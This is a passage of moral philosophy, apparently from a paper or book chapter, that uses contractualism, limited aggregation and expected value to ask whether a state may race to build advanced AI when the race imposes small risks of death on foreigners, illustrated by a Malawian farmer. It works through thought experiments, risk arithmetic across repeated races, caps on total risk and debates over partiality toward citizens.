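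Voorhoeve decides what counts as "sufficiently strong" by considering how far people may favour themselves. Suppose you are about to become paraplegic, a stranger has a fatal illness, and you can afford to treat only one of you. You may treat yourself, though it would be admirable to save the stranger. But you may not let the stranger die to spare yourself a headache. Paraplegia is therefore relevant to death, but a headache is not. If even the person with the headache ought to put the stranger first, nobody who takes that person's perspective can sympathise with pressing the claim.

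Curran turns this idea into what she calls the sacrifice test. A complaint against one harm is relevant to a complaint against another only if a person may refuse to suffer the first harm when suffering it would save somebody else from the second. She applies the test to small risks in an example called Risky Rescue. Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across the road, and nobody else is there to help. The road has poor visibility, so if he crosses, a car might hit and kill him, though the chance is very small. Harry ought to cross anyway, so Curran concludes that a complaint against a tiny risk of death is irrelevant to a complaint against a large one, just as a headache is irrelevant to a death.

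Some people told Curran they felt differently about an abstract version, in which you save someone from choking by entering a lottery with a small chance of death. She gives more weight to reactions to everyday risks, which seems reasonable for a theory meant to guide policy.

The farmer's competitor stands to gain 5 more hours of life, whereas the choking child would die without help. For the farmer, the test is therefore whether she may refuse a 1 in a million risk of death when accepting it would give a stranger those 5 hours. Suppose the person across Harry's road has dropped some keys down a drain and will waste the afternoon unless Harry brings a hook. If the road is dangerous, most people would probably say that Harry may stay where he is, which suggests that the farmer's complaint is relevant.

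The answer is less clear if we think of the farmer's loss as time. Someone who would not spend 21 minutes to save a stranger 5 hours seems rather mean, and perhaps does wrong. But there are two further reasons to count the farmer's complaint. First, limited aggregation exists largely to avoid disrespecting a person who has far more at stake than anyone else, and a citizen who misses 5 hours is hardly such a person. Second, Harry and the stranger are bystanders to each other's troubles, whereas the race would endanger the farmer in order to benefit the citizen. People may generally refuse more when someone else would impose the risk on them.

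Philosophers rarely say how much smaller one claim can be than another before it stops being relevant. Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, gives an example in which one should save twenty arms rather than one life, and twenty fingers rather than one arm, but one life rather than any number of fingers. If twenty is roughly the number needed to outweigh the larger harm, an arm counts for a twentieth of a life and is relevant to it, while a finger counts for a four-hundredth and is not. The citizen's 5 hours is about fourteen times the farmer's 21 minutes, so the farmer's complaint would be relevant on these figures. But the figures are only illustrative, and a stricter cut-off of ten to one would exclude it.

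Limited aggregation forbids the race if a complaint of 21 minutes is relevant to one of 5 hours, because the foreigners' total of 2.8 billion hours then outweighs the citizens' 1.7 billion. Otherwise, only the citizens' complaints count and the race may go ahead. The table gives the added risk above which each rule forbids the race in the running case.

| Rule for adding complaints | Highest permissible added risk |
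|---|---|
| No aggregation | 1 in 70,000 |
| Limited aggregation, if a complaint must be at least a tenth as strong as its competitor | 1 in 700,000 |
| Limited aggregation, if it must be at least a twentieth as strong | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Full aggregation | 1 in 1.65 million |

If the risk is above 1 in 70,000, a single foreigner's complaint is enough to rule out the race. If it is below 1 in 1.65 million, even the foreigners' total is too small to do so. Whether complaints may be added together therefore matters in the running case only when the risk lies between these two figures. At 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, all the rules forbid the race. At 1 in a million, the foreigners' total is larger, but the two totals would be equal if the race brought each foreigner an average benefit of just over 8 minutes.

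Adding complaints together matters more when some people would lose a great deal from restraint. Without aggregation, one patient who cannot wait for a cure is enough to justify the race at an added risk of 1 in 10,000, because her complaint is about fifty times as strong as a foreigner's. But few people would think the farmer obliged to run a 1 in 10,000 risk of death to improve a stranger's chance of a cure by one percentage point. If the farmer's complaint is relevant, so are those of the other foreigners, and it would take about 160 million such patients to outweigh them all. At a risk of 1 in a million, the patient's complaint is 5,000 times as strong as the farmer's, so it is much harder to argue that the farmer's is relevant.

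### When both sides face only a small risk

A government may say it is racing for safety rather than wealth, perhaps because it believes its country would be exposed to attack without the most advanced AI. Suppose that racing reduces each citizen's risk of dying in a national disaster by 2 in a million but raises each foreigner's risk of death by 1 in a million. On average, the race would then prevent 680 deaths among citizens and cause 8,000 among foreigners.

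Without aggregation, the state may race because each citizen's complaint against restraint is twice as strong as each foreigner's complaint against the race, which is a very unattractive result. With limited aggregation, the race is clearly impermissible. The farmer may surely refuse a 1 in a million risk of death when accepting it would only spare a stranger a risk of 2 in a million. Her complaint is therefore relevant, and foreigners outnumber citizens by about 23.5 to 1. Even if each citizen's whole gain of 5 hours came from a 1 in 70,000 reduction in their risk of death, the race would prevent only about 4,850 deaths on average.

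If the race protected each citizen by exactly as much as it endangered each foreigner, the strongest complaints on the two sides would be equal. Contractualists usually let numbers break such a tie, which they do not regard as adding complaints together. John Taurek would not allow even that. Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, retells Taurek's example of a medicine that can save either five people or one man, David, who needs the entire supply. Taurek argues that saving the five would be better for each of them and worse for David, but that there is nobody for whom it is better that five people live instead of one. On this view, which few contractualists accept, the foreigners' numbers never count, so the state would have no more reason to avoid endangering 8 billion people than to avoid endangering one.

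Curran's argument about Arthur's donation does not seem to count against adding such small risks, because Arthur's ten patients faced certain death. When a state races for safety, nobody on either side faces anything like that. It is almost certain that no foreigner will die because the state races, and equally certain that no citizen would die because it didn't.

Curran also objects that nobody suffers the sum of many tiny complaints. That is true here, but it is also true of many people's paralysis, and defenders of limited aggregation still think that enough cases of paralysis can outweigh a death. If they accepted the objection, they would have to reject all aggregation and accept the unattractive result about the 680 and the 8,000.

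In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran considers whether her reasoning has implausible implications. In her example Natural Disaster, a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing all 10 million inhabitants of a city. A government can either make the city safe or treat Donald, who lives elsewhere and will otherwise die of an illness. Making the city safe would save 5,000 lives on average, yet contractualists seem to have to treat Donald, because his complaint is 2,000 times as strong as that of any inhabitant. Curran admits that this is hard to accept. She replies that a government can justify a whole programme of protection against natural disasters, since over the years it will almost certainly save someone. For a single decision about one volcano, though, one would have to conclude either that Donald comes first or that a 1 in 2,000 risk of death is relevant when weighed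 against certain death.

### Adding people to a group

If the foreigners can win only through limited aggregation, it matters whether limited aggregation is coherent. Tomlin once accepted it but gave it up because of cases in which one group contains people with complaints of different strengths. In his main example, a lifeboat crew can rescue either a hundred people from a mild impairment or ten from a severe one. Mild impairments are relevant to severe ones, so the crew's ethics adviser tells them to rescue the hundred. On the way, they learn that someone in the larger group is dying. They speed up, but the adviser tells them to turn around and rescue the ten instead.

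The adviser has compared every complaint with the strongest one in the whole situation, which is now the complaint against death. Mild impairments are too minor to be weighed against death, so the hundred mildly impaired people no longer count. That leaves one dying person against ten severely impaired people, and the ten win. Adding the dying person to the hundred therefore made their group lose. Tomlin thinks adding someone to a group should never make it less worth saving, and most people will agree.

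Comparing each complaint only with those on the other side would instead save the hundred, but it fails in other cases. Suppose the complaints of ten people with severe impairments narrowly outweigh that of one dying person. Now one person with a mild impairment joins the dying person, and a billion people with the same mild impairment join the ten. The newcomer on the dying person's side counts because a mild impairment is relevant to a severe one, but the billion do not count because a mild impairment is not relevant to death. The verdict therefore switches to the dying person's side, although the other side gained far more people.

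In reality, foreigners and citizens do not all have equal complaints, so a government that used limited aggregation could face the same problem. In some cases, learning that the race would certainly kill one particular foreigner could strengthen the case for racing. The victim's complaint would make the other foreigners' small complaints irrelevant, but the larger complaints of some sick citizens would still count and might outweigh the victim's.

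Tomlin discusses a possible repair that Victor Tadros has developed. We start with the strongest complaint and ask whether the complaints on the other side that are relevant to it are enough to match it. If they are, we set the matched complaints aside and repeat the process with the next strongest. A small complaint can then count against other small ones without counting against a death. Tomlin still worries that, once the large complaints have cancelled out, a single headache could decide whether hundreds of thousands of people live. This result is odd but seems less damaging than turning the lifeboat around, since it arises only when all the more serious complaints are evenly balanced.

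Joe Horton posed a related dilemma, which Hart discusses in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. Suppose a hospital should treat five people who will each lose a limb rather than one who will die, and a thousand who will each lose a finger rather than a hundred who will become paraplegic. Now suppose the two choices are combined, so that the hospital must treat either the dying person and the hundred facing paraplegia, or everyone who would lose a limb or a finger. Hart thinks it should treat the dying person and those facing paraplegia, even though the limb and finger groups each had priority when the choices were separate. Hart argues that every version of limited aggregation must sometimes allow such a reversal.

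Hart compares this to a football team that is better in every position but loses because its players do not work well together. A death in the first ward changes whether lost fingers in the second matter, just as one player can change how useful another is. This is a good reply only if one already accepts that a stronger complaint can make a weaker one irrelevant.

Critics also object that an option nobody will choose can change the verdict. Voorhoeve considers a choice between saving a thousand people from paraplegia and saving a billion people from each losing a finger. Suppose it is right to save the billion. If saving one person's life then becomes a third option, the lost fingers are no longer relevant, and one should prevent the paraplegia and let that person die. Voorhoeve defends this with the example of someone with a spare room who has permissibly decided not to take in an asylum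 seeker. An old friend then asks to stay, as the owner promised years ago. The owner may not break the promise just to live alone, but may break it to give the room to the asylum seeker. The friend's request changes what the owner should do even though the owner does not grant it. The example shows that such a pattern can be reasonable, but the friend has a special claim on the owner because of the promise, and nobody has promised the dying person anything.

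### Small risks and long corridors

Limited aggregation has to deal with risks as well as harms that are certain to occur. Lazar (2016) observes in *Aggregation and Risk* that nobody thinks we must always prioritize a chance of saving a life, however small the chance. Minor benefits must therefore be able to outweigh a sufficiently remote risk of death. This is one reason to discount complaints before judging which are relevant, as Curran does.

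Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues that such concessions lead to contradiction. In Wu's retelling, suppose you can cure someone's headache by snapping your fingers, but with a tiny chance, 1 in N, of killing someone else. You should snap, just as you may drive to a shop to buy someone an aspirin. But you should not cure N headaches if doing so will certainly kill one person, however large N is.

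Suppose you walk down a corridor with N rooms on each side and a button between each pair of rooms. Pressing a button cures the headache of the person on the left and gives the person on the right a ticket in a lottery with N tickets. At the end, someone draws a ticket and kills whoever holds it. Each button involves the same trade-off as snapping your fingers, so it seems you should press every one. But if you do, one person is certain to be killed in exchange for curing N headaches, which is impermissible under limited aggregation.

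Wu replies that the problem has little to do with risk, because it also arises in a series of rescues on different days whose outcomes are certain. In that series, someone who makes the right choice each day ends up saving fewer people from each kind of harm. The argument assumes that a series of choices is right whenever each choice in it is right, and that choosing the series is no different from choosing its outcome directly. Wu argues that these assumptions together conflict with intuitive judgements about other cases, though some of these are disputed. In one case, a machine gives you electric shocks. Each time you press its button, you receive $10,000 and the pain increases by a barely noticeable amount. Each press seems worth it, but after a thousand you are in agony and would have done better to refuse the whole $10 million.

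Wu concludes that people must decide whether to judge each choice on its own or the plan as a whole. Horton objects to both. If you judge each choice on its own, it can be right to take each of three steps but wrong to go directly to the same result. If you judge the plan as a whole, what you should do on Monday may depend on whether your heart will fail before Wednesday. Wu replies that each objection assumes the other way of judging is correct.

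The reply shows that limited aggregation can be consistent, but a government must still decide whether to judge the race stage by stage or as a single plan. If ministers judged each stage separately, they might approve every stage of a race that they would have rejected as a whole. The farmer has good reason to insist that they judge the plan, because they can usually foresee the later stages and every stage puts the same life, hers, at risk.

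### Frick's miners

Another way to make the foreigners' numbers count is to admit that contractualism is incomplete. Frick does this in response to a difficulty for his own view, which Rüger sets out using Frick's Miners example. In it, a trapped miner will die unless his employers pay for a costly rescue. For the same money, they could make the mine safer for 100 others who will work there, reducing each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% and preventing two deaths on average. Frick thinks they should rescue the trapped man because his complaint is fifty times as strong as anyone else's.

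Miners 1,000 is the same except that 1,000 others will work in the mine, so the safety work would prevent about 20 deaths. Comparing complaints one by one still favours the trapped man. Frick concedes that ex ante contractualism "goes too far" here, and that with enough deaths at stake one should let the man die. He would scale back contractualism's ambitions and let other principles assist it, including one that gives weight to the "much greater loss of life" that rescuing the man would lead to.

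It is hard to tell whether this would help the foreigners at an added risk of 1 in a million. In Miners, total loss of life favours the safety work by two to one, and Frick does not think that is enough. In the running case, the totals favour the foreigners by only about 1.65 to one. But the absolute difference is far larger. The foreigners' net loss of 1.1 billion hours is equivalent to about 3,150 lives of 40 years each, compared with a difference of one life in Miners and 19 in Miners 1,000. Frick gives no formula for deciding whether the ratio or the difference matters more.

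Miners 1,000 also differs from the race because the miners' risks are independent, so several more of them are practically certain to die if the employers rescue the trapped man. The foreigners' risk is correlated, and the chance that the race kills none of them is 999,999 in a million. Frick's extra principle helps the farmer only if a "loss of life" can include deaths that will almost certainly not occur.

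Rüger calls Frick's move ad hoc. Scanlon allows for other values only outside the morality of what people owe to one another, whereas Frick brings them inside it. Ex post contractualists could do the same whenever their own theory gave an awkward answer. Rüger suspects that contractualism no longer explains very much if its defenders can appeal to total well-being whenever they dislike a verdict.

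That may be too harsh, since most moral views balance more than one consideration. For the farmer, however, the move changes why the race is wrong. The government would have to refrain, as she wanted, but only because of how much life was at stake in total. Neither she nor any other foreigner, taken singly, would have a reasonable objection to the race.

If complaints can be added together, the state could also cite the combined gains of its 340 million citizens, which the ban on adding complaints had excluded. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, it could also cite all the patients worldwide whom faster progress might save. Limited aggregation seems the better way for a contractualist to count the foreigners, because she first asks what each person could insist on for her own sake and only then adds complaints. This stays closer to justifying a policy to individuals.

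### Going by expected value

Someone who finds all this too complicated may prefer to abandon contractualism and maximise expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choosing the option with the highest total. In the running case, the race is then wrong whenever

*p* × 8 billion × 40 years > 340 million × 5 hours,

where *p* is the added risk. It gives the same limit as full aggregation, about 1 in 1.65 million. It also avoids turning the lifeboat around, and it treats a single large decision in the same way as many small ones.

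But maximising expected value protects the foreigners only because there are so many of them. Suppose the race endangered only the 400,000 inhabitants of one small country, and raised each one's risk of death by 1 in 100. Each would lose 146 days of life expectancy, about 700 times what a citizen of the racing state gains. Yet their total loss would be 1.4 billion hours, which is less than the citizens' gain of 1.7 billion, so maximising expected value would permit the race, for the same reason that it would leave Jones in agony if enough people were watching the football. The race would be impermissible without aggregation, and almost certainly with limited aggregation too, since a gain of 5 hours hardly seems relevant to a loss of 146 days. Limited aggregation can therefore protect a small number of people from a large risk, as well as a very large number from a small one.

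Expected value also gives enormous weight to tiny probabilities of vast losses. If everyone who might ever live counts, human extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of 8 billion people. Curran reports that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, using assumptions they regard as very conservative, estimate that at least 100 trillion people are still to come. If each of their lives counted for just 40 years, the highest permissible risk would fall from 1 in 1.65 million to about 1 in 20 billion. Nobody can estimate the danger of an AI race that precisely. A government could also reply that racing had a 1 in 10 billion chance of *preventing* extinction, and the decision would then depend on which side had made the better guess about a tiny probability.

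Philosophers call theories that do this fanatical, and many think this is a reason to reject them. One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some limit, but the limit is difficult to choose. A limit of 1 in a million would suit the state, but British regulators thought it worth protecting people near a radioactive waste site from an annual risk of that size, so it is hardly too small to matter.

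Limited aggregation gives a less arbitrary answer. People who never come to exist have no complaint, and the farmer's complaint weakens as the catastrophe becomes less likely, however many others share it. At a risk of 1 in 20 billion, the race would shorten her life expectancy by less than a tenth of a second. She could not decently refuse to give that up so that a stranger could gain 5 hours, so her complaint would be irrelevant, as would the same complaint from each of the other 8 billion people.

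## Repeated risks and the general principle that would permit them

The farmer can also strengthen her complaint without adding anyone else's to it. The running case counts a single race by a single state, in which she loses 21 minutes at the lowest level of risk. But contractualists test principles, and a principle that permits this race also permits later races and races by other states. If she would have to live with all of them, she may count them all in her complaint.

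Scanlon wrote in 1998 that anyone judging a principle must consider "the consequences of general performance or nonperformance of such actions" as well as those of particular acts. Murphy quotes this passage in *Nonlegislative Justification* to attack it. Small effects can add up within one life, as in Parfit's pollution example. Scanlon calls this intrapersonal aggregation, and he thinks it also matters for people who have to act on a principle. For someone who often walks past a pond where children play unsupervised, rescuing one drowning child might be a small burden, but the same duty could become a heavy burden if she had to do it constantly.

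Ashford (2003), in *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism*, argues that general principles of this kind demand a great deal of people. Scanlon's Rescue Principle, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires people to prevent something very bad from happening to someone if this takes only "a slight or even moderate sacrifice". A single donation to an aid agency is a slight sacrifice, but there is always another person in need, so the duty returns as soon as the donor has given. Scanlon lets the donor count what she has already given, so the duty eventually ends. Ashford thinks contractualists can't accept this limit, because someone who will die without help can reject a principle that excuses the donor from a great sacrifice, such as most of her income and much of her spare time, as long as that is still much less bad than dying.

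This reasoning helps the farmer, because if a donor may add up everything a principle costs her over a lifetime, the farmer may add up the risks that a principle imposes on her. It also makes it harder for citizens to reject restraint on the ground that they would give up their 5 hours repeatedly, since even a large total may be small compared with a life.

### How the risks add up

Suppose that nine states, as many as have nuclear weapons, all race, and that each adds 1 in 10,000 to the risk of worldwide catastrophe every year. The chance of a catastrophe within 50 years is then

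1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^(9 × 50) ≈ 4.4%.

The farmer has only 40 years left, and a catastrophe late in that period would take fewer years from her than an early one. Even so, this permission shortens her life expectancy by about 260 days, compared with 35 hours for one race by one state at the same level of risk. If each state added a 1 in 100 risk every year, the chance of a catastrophe within 50 years would be about 99%.

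All 260 days come out of the same life, so adding them up respects the separateness of persons, and a contractualist who refuses to add together different people's complaints can accept the sum. A football fan who misses fifteen minutes of one match has little to complain of, but if she missed fifteen minutes every evening for 40 years, her own complaint would be substantial without adding any other fan's. A general permission would also make the burden of living under a risk, which Suikkanen counts separately, last a lifetime.

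Häggström makes a similar calculation about AI companies. He reports that Aaronson would accept a 2% chance of extinction, which Aaronson calls his "Faust parameter", from continued AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and GPT-7 too, and for every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. After "a few dozen releases", he writes, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. At 2% each, 35 releases are enough, because the chance of surviving them all is 0.98^35, or about 49%. Aaronson need not accept 2% per release, since his limit applies to the total risk.

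Both sums are correct only if the steps are independent, so that getting through one safely tells us nothing about the next. If they aren't, the true total could be lower or higher. Perhaps the 2% reflects doubt about a single fact, such as whether systems of a certain type would ever turn on people. The first release might then settle the question, and 35 releases would be hardly more dangerous than one. The same is true of the nine states if they all build much the same thing. But later systems will probably be more capable than earlier ones, and the safe release of a system too weak to do harm is little evidence that a stronger one will be safe. If each step is more dangerous than the last, the totals are too low. A government that expects the total to stay small because the steps are connected should be able to say what it has learned from the earlier ones.

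Repetition also weakens the reassurance that any one race will probably kill nobody. Curran compares a programme of disaster prevention with holding a ticket in each of many lotteries whose prize is saving 100,000 lives. One ticket will almost certainly save nobody, but someone with enough tickets can expect to save people. Similarly, a general permission to race makes deaths more likely than one race does, though they remain improbable for a very long time. If nine states each imposed a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe every year, the chance of a catastrophe would take about 770 years to reach 50%. Over 50 years it would be about 4.4%, so an ex post contractualist must still discount the loss of life by about 95.6%, compared with 99.99% for a single race.

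### The benefits add up too

The state may object that the farmer has counted only the losses. If its citizens gain 5 hours from each year of racing, they gain 200 hours in 40 years. At an added risk of 1 in a million a year, the farmer's loss from that one state grows over the same period from 21 minutes to about 7 hours. The citizen's complaint against restraint is still much stronger. So repetition alone does not help the farmer's case if the state's citizens benefit every time.

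The farmer's complaint does get stronger relative to a citizen's when more states race, because each citizen gains only from her own state's race but bears the risks from all the others. Suppose nine states each race once, and each race adds a risk of 1 in a million. The farmer loses nine times 21 minutes, or about 3.2 hours. A citizen of one of the nine gains 5 hours from her own state's race but loses 2.8 hours from the other eight, for a net gain of 2.2 hours. The farmer now has the stronger complaint, even without counting any other foreigner's loss, although a single race at this level of risk seemed permissible. The break-even risk falls from 1 in 70,000 for one state racing alone to about 1 in 1.2 million for each of the nine.

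At a risk of 1 in 10,000, a citizen would lose 280 hours from the other states' racing and gain 5 from her own state's. She would be better off if no state had permission to race, so the farmer would not be the only one to reject the principle. The gain may also be smaller than 5 hours, since only one country can be first. If the whole benefit goes to the winner and the nine have equal chances, each citizen's expected gain is about half an hour, and the general permission is bad for everybody even at a risk of 1 in a million.

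Scanlon answers an objection from Parfit in much the same way. In Parfit's example, Grey could give White an organ that would add many more years to White's life than Grey would lose. Parfit infers that White could reasonably reject a principle that lets Grey keep it. Scanlon replies that White would gain less from the opposite principle than it seems, because White would have to give up the organ as soon as someone else would benefit more from it. Similarly, a citizen who claims 5 hours under a general permission to race exposes herself to risks from every other state that claims the same. The farmer is in a worse position than either Grey or White, since Malawi is unlikely ever to use the permission.

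A racing state might describe the permission more broadly still. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests telling Jeb, the farmer under the flight path, that although he gets nothing out of air travel, he benefits from a society in which people may pursue their own goals, including some that put others at slight risk. The farmer in Malawi also benefits from this freedom, but she would keep nearly all of it under a principle that let people drive, fly and invent things while forbidding states to race in ways that endanger the whole world. Curran notices a similar difficulty in her own defence of disaster-prevention programmes, since a useless measure could "piggyback" on an otherwise good programme. The state has to show what the farmer would lose if the general freedom to take risks excluded racing.

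### How broadly to describe the principle

The state can also try to make the principle narrower. "Any state may race" licenses all nine. "A state may race when a rival is close" might license only two, and only for some of the time. If each state adds 1 in 10,000 in every year that it races, the totals are very different:

| Who may race | Years of racing, added across states | Chance of catastrophe within 50 years |
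|---|---|---|
| Two states, during the 10 years when they are close | 20 | 0.2% |
| One state, every year | 50 | 0.5% |
| Nine states, every year | 450 | 4.4% |

*Generic Moral Grounding* (2020) describes a general problem with contractualist principles, which seem to cover too much because the reasons that support them are present in only some of the cases they govern. A state with an unusually good reason to race could fairly complain if the farmer rejected its race because of what eight less scrupulous states might do with the same permission.

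Scanlon allows principles to have exceptions. A promise normally binds, but perhaps not when breaking it is the only way to help someone in serious need. He doubts that one can say in advance how serious the need must be, but the exception must not be so wide that people can no longer rely on promises. The clause about a close rival could easily become that wide. Once one state races because another is close behind, the other has a close rival too, and both may keep racing every year. Governments also tend to judge for themselves how close their rivals are. The farmer can't check, so the clause gives her little assurance. Scanlon made a related point in his 1998 book, which Murphy quotes, that finer-grained principles "create more uncertainty" and require people to gather more information before they know what a principle requires.

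How broad the principle should be probably depends on the government's stated reason for racing. The government can't name only itself in the principle, because the principle has to apply to anyone in the same position. If its reason is that its citizens would benefit from being first, eight other governments have the same reason, and the farmer may count the risks from all nine. If its reason is that a reckless rival is about to overtake it, fewer governments share that reason, and she should count fewer risks. But the government would then have to stop racing when the rival stopped or fell behind, and it would help if someone outside the government could tell when this had happened.

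### One state's share

Murphy thinks it is a mistake for moral philosophers to ask what would happen if everyone accepted a principle. Legislators may ask this because they can expect people to obey the laws they make, but philosophers have no such power. Murphy might devise a better zoning code for New York, but it would be "mad" to tell the neighbours that their legal building work was immoral because this imaginary code prohibited it. The state could make the same objection to the 4.4% figure, which applies only if nine states race. If only one does, the farmer never faces the other eight risks.

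This is a good objection if few states are likely to race. If Rendall and his co-authors are right that China is not yet determined to race, the true number of racers may be closer to one than to nine. Someone persuaded by Murphy should then leave out the imaginary racers, and at a risk of 1 in a million the farmer loses the advantage those racers gave her.

She may still count the later risks that the same state will impose on her. Murphy accepts adding up risks this way, because anyone who relies on a principle in one case should be prepared to follow it in similar cases later. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, one state racing for 40 years shortens her life expectancy by about 29 days, while each of its citizens gains 200 hours, or just over 8 days. She may also count the risks from other states if they really are racing, since those risks are then no longer hypothetical.

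In that case the state can fall back on the simpler answer that it controls only its own share of the risk. James discusses something similar on a much smaller scale in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*. A careful driver on a trip to the shops may ignore the tiny chance of killing someone, but a regulator who knows that people make thousands of such trips may have to take that chance into account when setting the rules. A state capable of building the most advanced AI seems closer to the regulator, because it has few competitors, can see roughly what they are doing, and helps to make whatever rules they will all live under. It does not control the total risk, but it has far more influence over it than any driver has over road deaths.

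### A cap on the total

Scanlon points out that someone who keeps having to rescue children from the pond has options besides rescuing them forever and letting them drown. People could put up a fence or hire a lifeguard. The equivalent for the race would be a limit on the total risk that states may impose, with each state allowed a share. If nine states race once each, the farmer's complaint and a citizen's are equally strong at a combined risk of about 1 in 130,000, so each state's share would be 1 in 1.2 million.

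The farmer has less reason to reject such a cap than a separate permission for each state, because separate permissions let her risk grow with every state that joins the race, while a cap keeps it the same. Citizens of the racing states would also find the cap hard to reject, because if the alternative is nine races at a risk of 1 in 10,000 each, every citizen loses 275 hours on balance without it.

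They would disagree about the shares. Equal shares for every state would let a country of one million people create as much danger as a country of 340 million. Shares proportional to population would favour the largest countries. States that had already raced might have used up most of the allowance, and latecomers could reasonably complain. Scanlon's theory does not determine which scheme states should choose, but his Principle of Established Practices applies once they have adopted one. It covers cases where people need some shared practice to prevent a result that each of them has strong reason not to want. If most of them already accept a practice that is neither unfair nor needlessly burdensome, it is wrong to break it. A state that exceeded its share would therefore act wrongly even if the excess by itself made almost no difference to the farmer.

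A cap this low would be very difficult to apply, because nobody can currently show that a powerful AI system carries a risk below 1 in 1.2 million. Häggström thinks developers should have to show that a system's risk is small before releasing it, and that their tests so far fail to do so. If states had to meet the same standard, none could prove that it was within its share, so for now the cap would forbid all of them to race.

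Until states agree on a cap, no state is bound to keep to a particular share. A state that quietly kept to one would make the farmer a little safer, since eight racing states are less dangerous than nine. But Scanlon's duty to help establish a missing norm applies here too, and secret restraint would give the other eight no reason to think anyone was willing to join them in a limit.

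## Whether a state may give its own citizens' objections more weight

The running case gives an hour of the farmer's life the same weight as an hour of a citizen's. Most governments do not weigh foreigners' and citizens' lives equally, and many philosophers think they need not. If the racing state may give its citizens' objections more weight than foreigners', it might be able to justify a race that equal weighting would forbid.

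### Who must receive a justification

Under Scanlon's contractualism, the government owes the farmer a justification, although a nationalist might deny this because she does not belong to its political community. Scanlon holds that people have a claim to justification because they can assess reasons and act on them, and the farmer can do that wherever she lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly describes contractualist principles as global in scope. Scanlon now suspects that building a specific moral theory on the idea of justifiability to others was a mistake, but he still finds the idea itself appealing, and it is enough to include the farmer among those owed a justification.

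Other philosophers tie some duties to shared institutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) traces this view to Rawls, who held that inequalities within a society must benefit its worst-off members but did not apply the same rule between societies. Michael Blake explains the difference by arguing that a state forces its citizens to obey the laws that settle who owns what, so it must justify the resulting inequalities to them. Thomas Nagel's *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) goes further, arguing that justice does not apply outside the state at all, because only a state coerces people in their own name.

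The farmer is asking the racing state not to endanger her life. These views would defeat a claim to an equal share of the state's wealth, but even Nagel accepts a universal duty to prevent people from starving or being assaulted or murdered, though he considers it a humanitarian duty rather than a matter of justice. *Duties to the Global Poor and Minimalism about Global Justice* classes Nagel, Rawls and David Miller as minimalists, who recognise only minor duties to help foreigners. One such duty might be easy rescue, the duty to give up a small amount to help someone in need. Five hours is a small amount, so even a minimalist might expect citizens to give it up to protect the farmer from a serious risk.

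Critics of Blake and Nagel reply that states coerce foreigners too, for instance by keeping them out at the border. This reply does not fit the race very well, because the racing state does not order the farmer to do anything. Miriam Ronzoni's argument fits better. She asks whether the power that states exercise over one another gives them reason to create shared institutions where none exist. If it does, a racing state can't use the lack of a world authority over AI as an excuse, because its power over people like the farmer is a reason to set one up.

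### Principles that an outsider could accept

Contractualists can allow a government to favour its citizens, but they have to justify this, not assume it by giving citizens' complaints extra weight from the start. The government should compare everyone's complaints, including the farmer's, at their ordinary strength, and ask whether outsiders could reasonably reject a principle that permits favouritism. Singer (2004) proposes a similar test, in which special duties to fellow citizens must be justifiable from an impartial standpoint. He points out that some people have felt just as strongly about duties to their own race or religion, so strong feelings alone don't justify such duties. But Singer is a utilitarian, and a contractualist needs a principle that the farmer in particular could accept.

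Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, gives the farmer a reason to accept the principle that a state may prefer its citizens when distributing benefits. He thinks special duties are general duties that people have divided up among themselves. Swimmers are safer with one appointed lifeguard than with a hundred bathers all trying to help, and hospital patients do better with their own doctor than with a small fraction of every doctor's time. States divide up the work of looking after people in the same way. The farmer benefits from having a government whose job is to know what her district needs, so she has reason to want each government to attend to its own people first.

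The farmer would not accept every version of this principle. Malawi has much less to distribute than the racing state, and she could object to a rule that let rich countries keep everything while her children starved. Nagel doubts that any principle of aid is immune to reasonable rejection, because he suspects each one will either demand too much of the affluent or do too little for the destitute. Perhaps she could accept favouritism only once everyone's basic needs were met. But this difficulty concerns how much help rich countries owe her, whereas her objection to the race is about the risk it imposes on her.

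The farmer can reject a principle that lets a state expose outsiders to any risk of death, however large, for its citizens' gain. A total ban on such risks would be no better, because it would bring back the problem of air travel. An acceptable principle therefore needs a limit, and if everyone counts equally, the limit in the running case is the break-even risk of about 1 in 70,000. A state that wants a higher limit has to give outsiders a reason to accept the extra risk.

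Goodin's division of labour does not justify endangering foreigners to protect citizens. It explains why a lifeguard may watch one beach and leave the next to somebody else, but not why he may drive his boat through the swimmers there to reach his own beach sooner. Goodin also assumes that everyone has a protector who is able to do the job. If someone's protector can't, all states share a residual responsibility for her, and none of them may press its own citizens' claims strongly at her expense. Malawi's government can vaccinate the farmer and police her village, but it can hardly protect her from an AI system built on another continent, so with respect to this danger she is in nearly the same position as a stateless person.

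The state might appeal to reciprocity instead. People in many countries fly, so each country's citizens can accept the risk from other countries' planes in return for flying their own. Two racing states could perhaps offer each other's citizens a similar justification, but neither could offer it to the farmer, because Malawi is in no position to race.

International law suggests that reciprocity can justify harms mostly within a country. Goodin lists several harms that a state may do to its own citizens but not to foreigners, such as damming a river to the disadvantage of people downstream or letting factories emit fumes that damage people's health. American law limited the liability of nuclear operators to $560 million, but Goodin argues that international law would not have recognised that limit for Canadian victims if the Fermi reactor in Detroit had polluted Canada. One explanation is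 that citizens belong to a mutual-benefit society and accept occasional harms in return for its advantages. Outsiders get none of these advantages, so they have no such obligation to accept the harms.

Goodin does not think mutual benefit can be the basis of duties to compatriots. Many countries deny full benefits to foreign workers who have contributed for years. They also provide, rightly, for citizens who have been severely disabled since birth and will never contribute as much as they receive. If these duties depended on contribution, a Malawian engineer in one of the racing state's laboratories would deserve more protection than many of its citizens.

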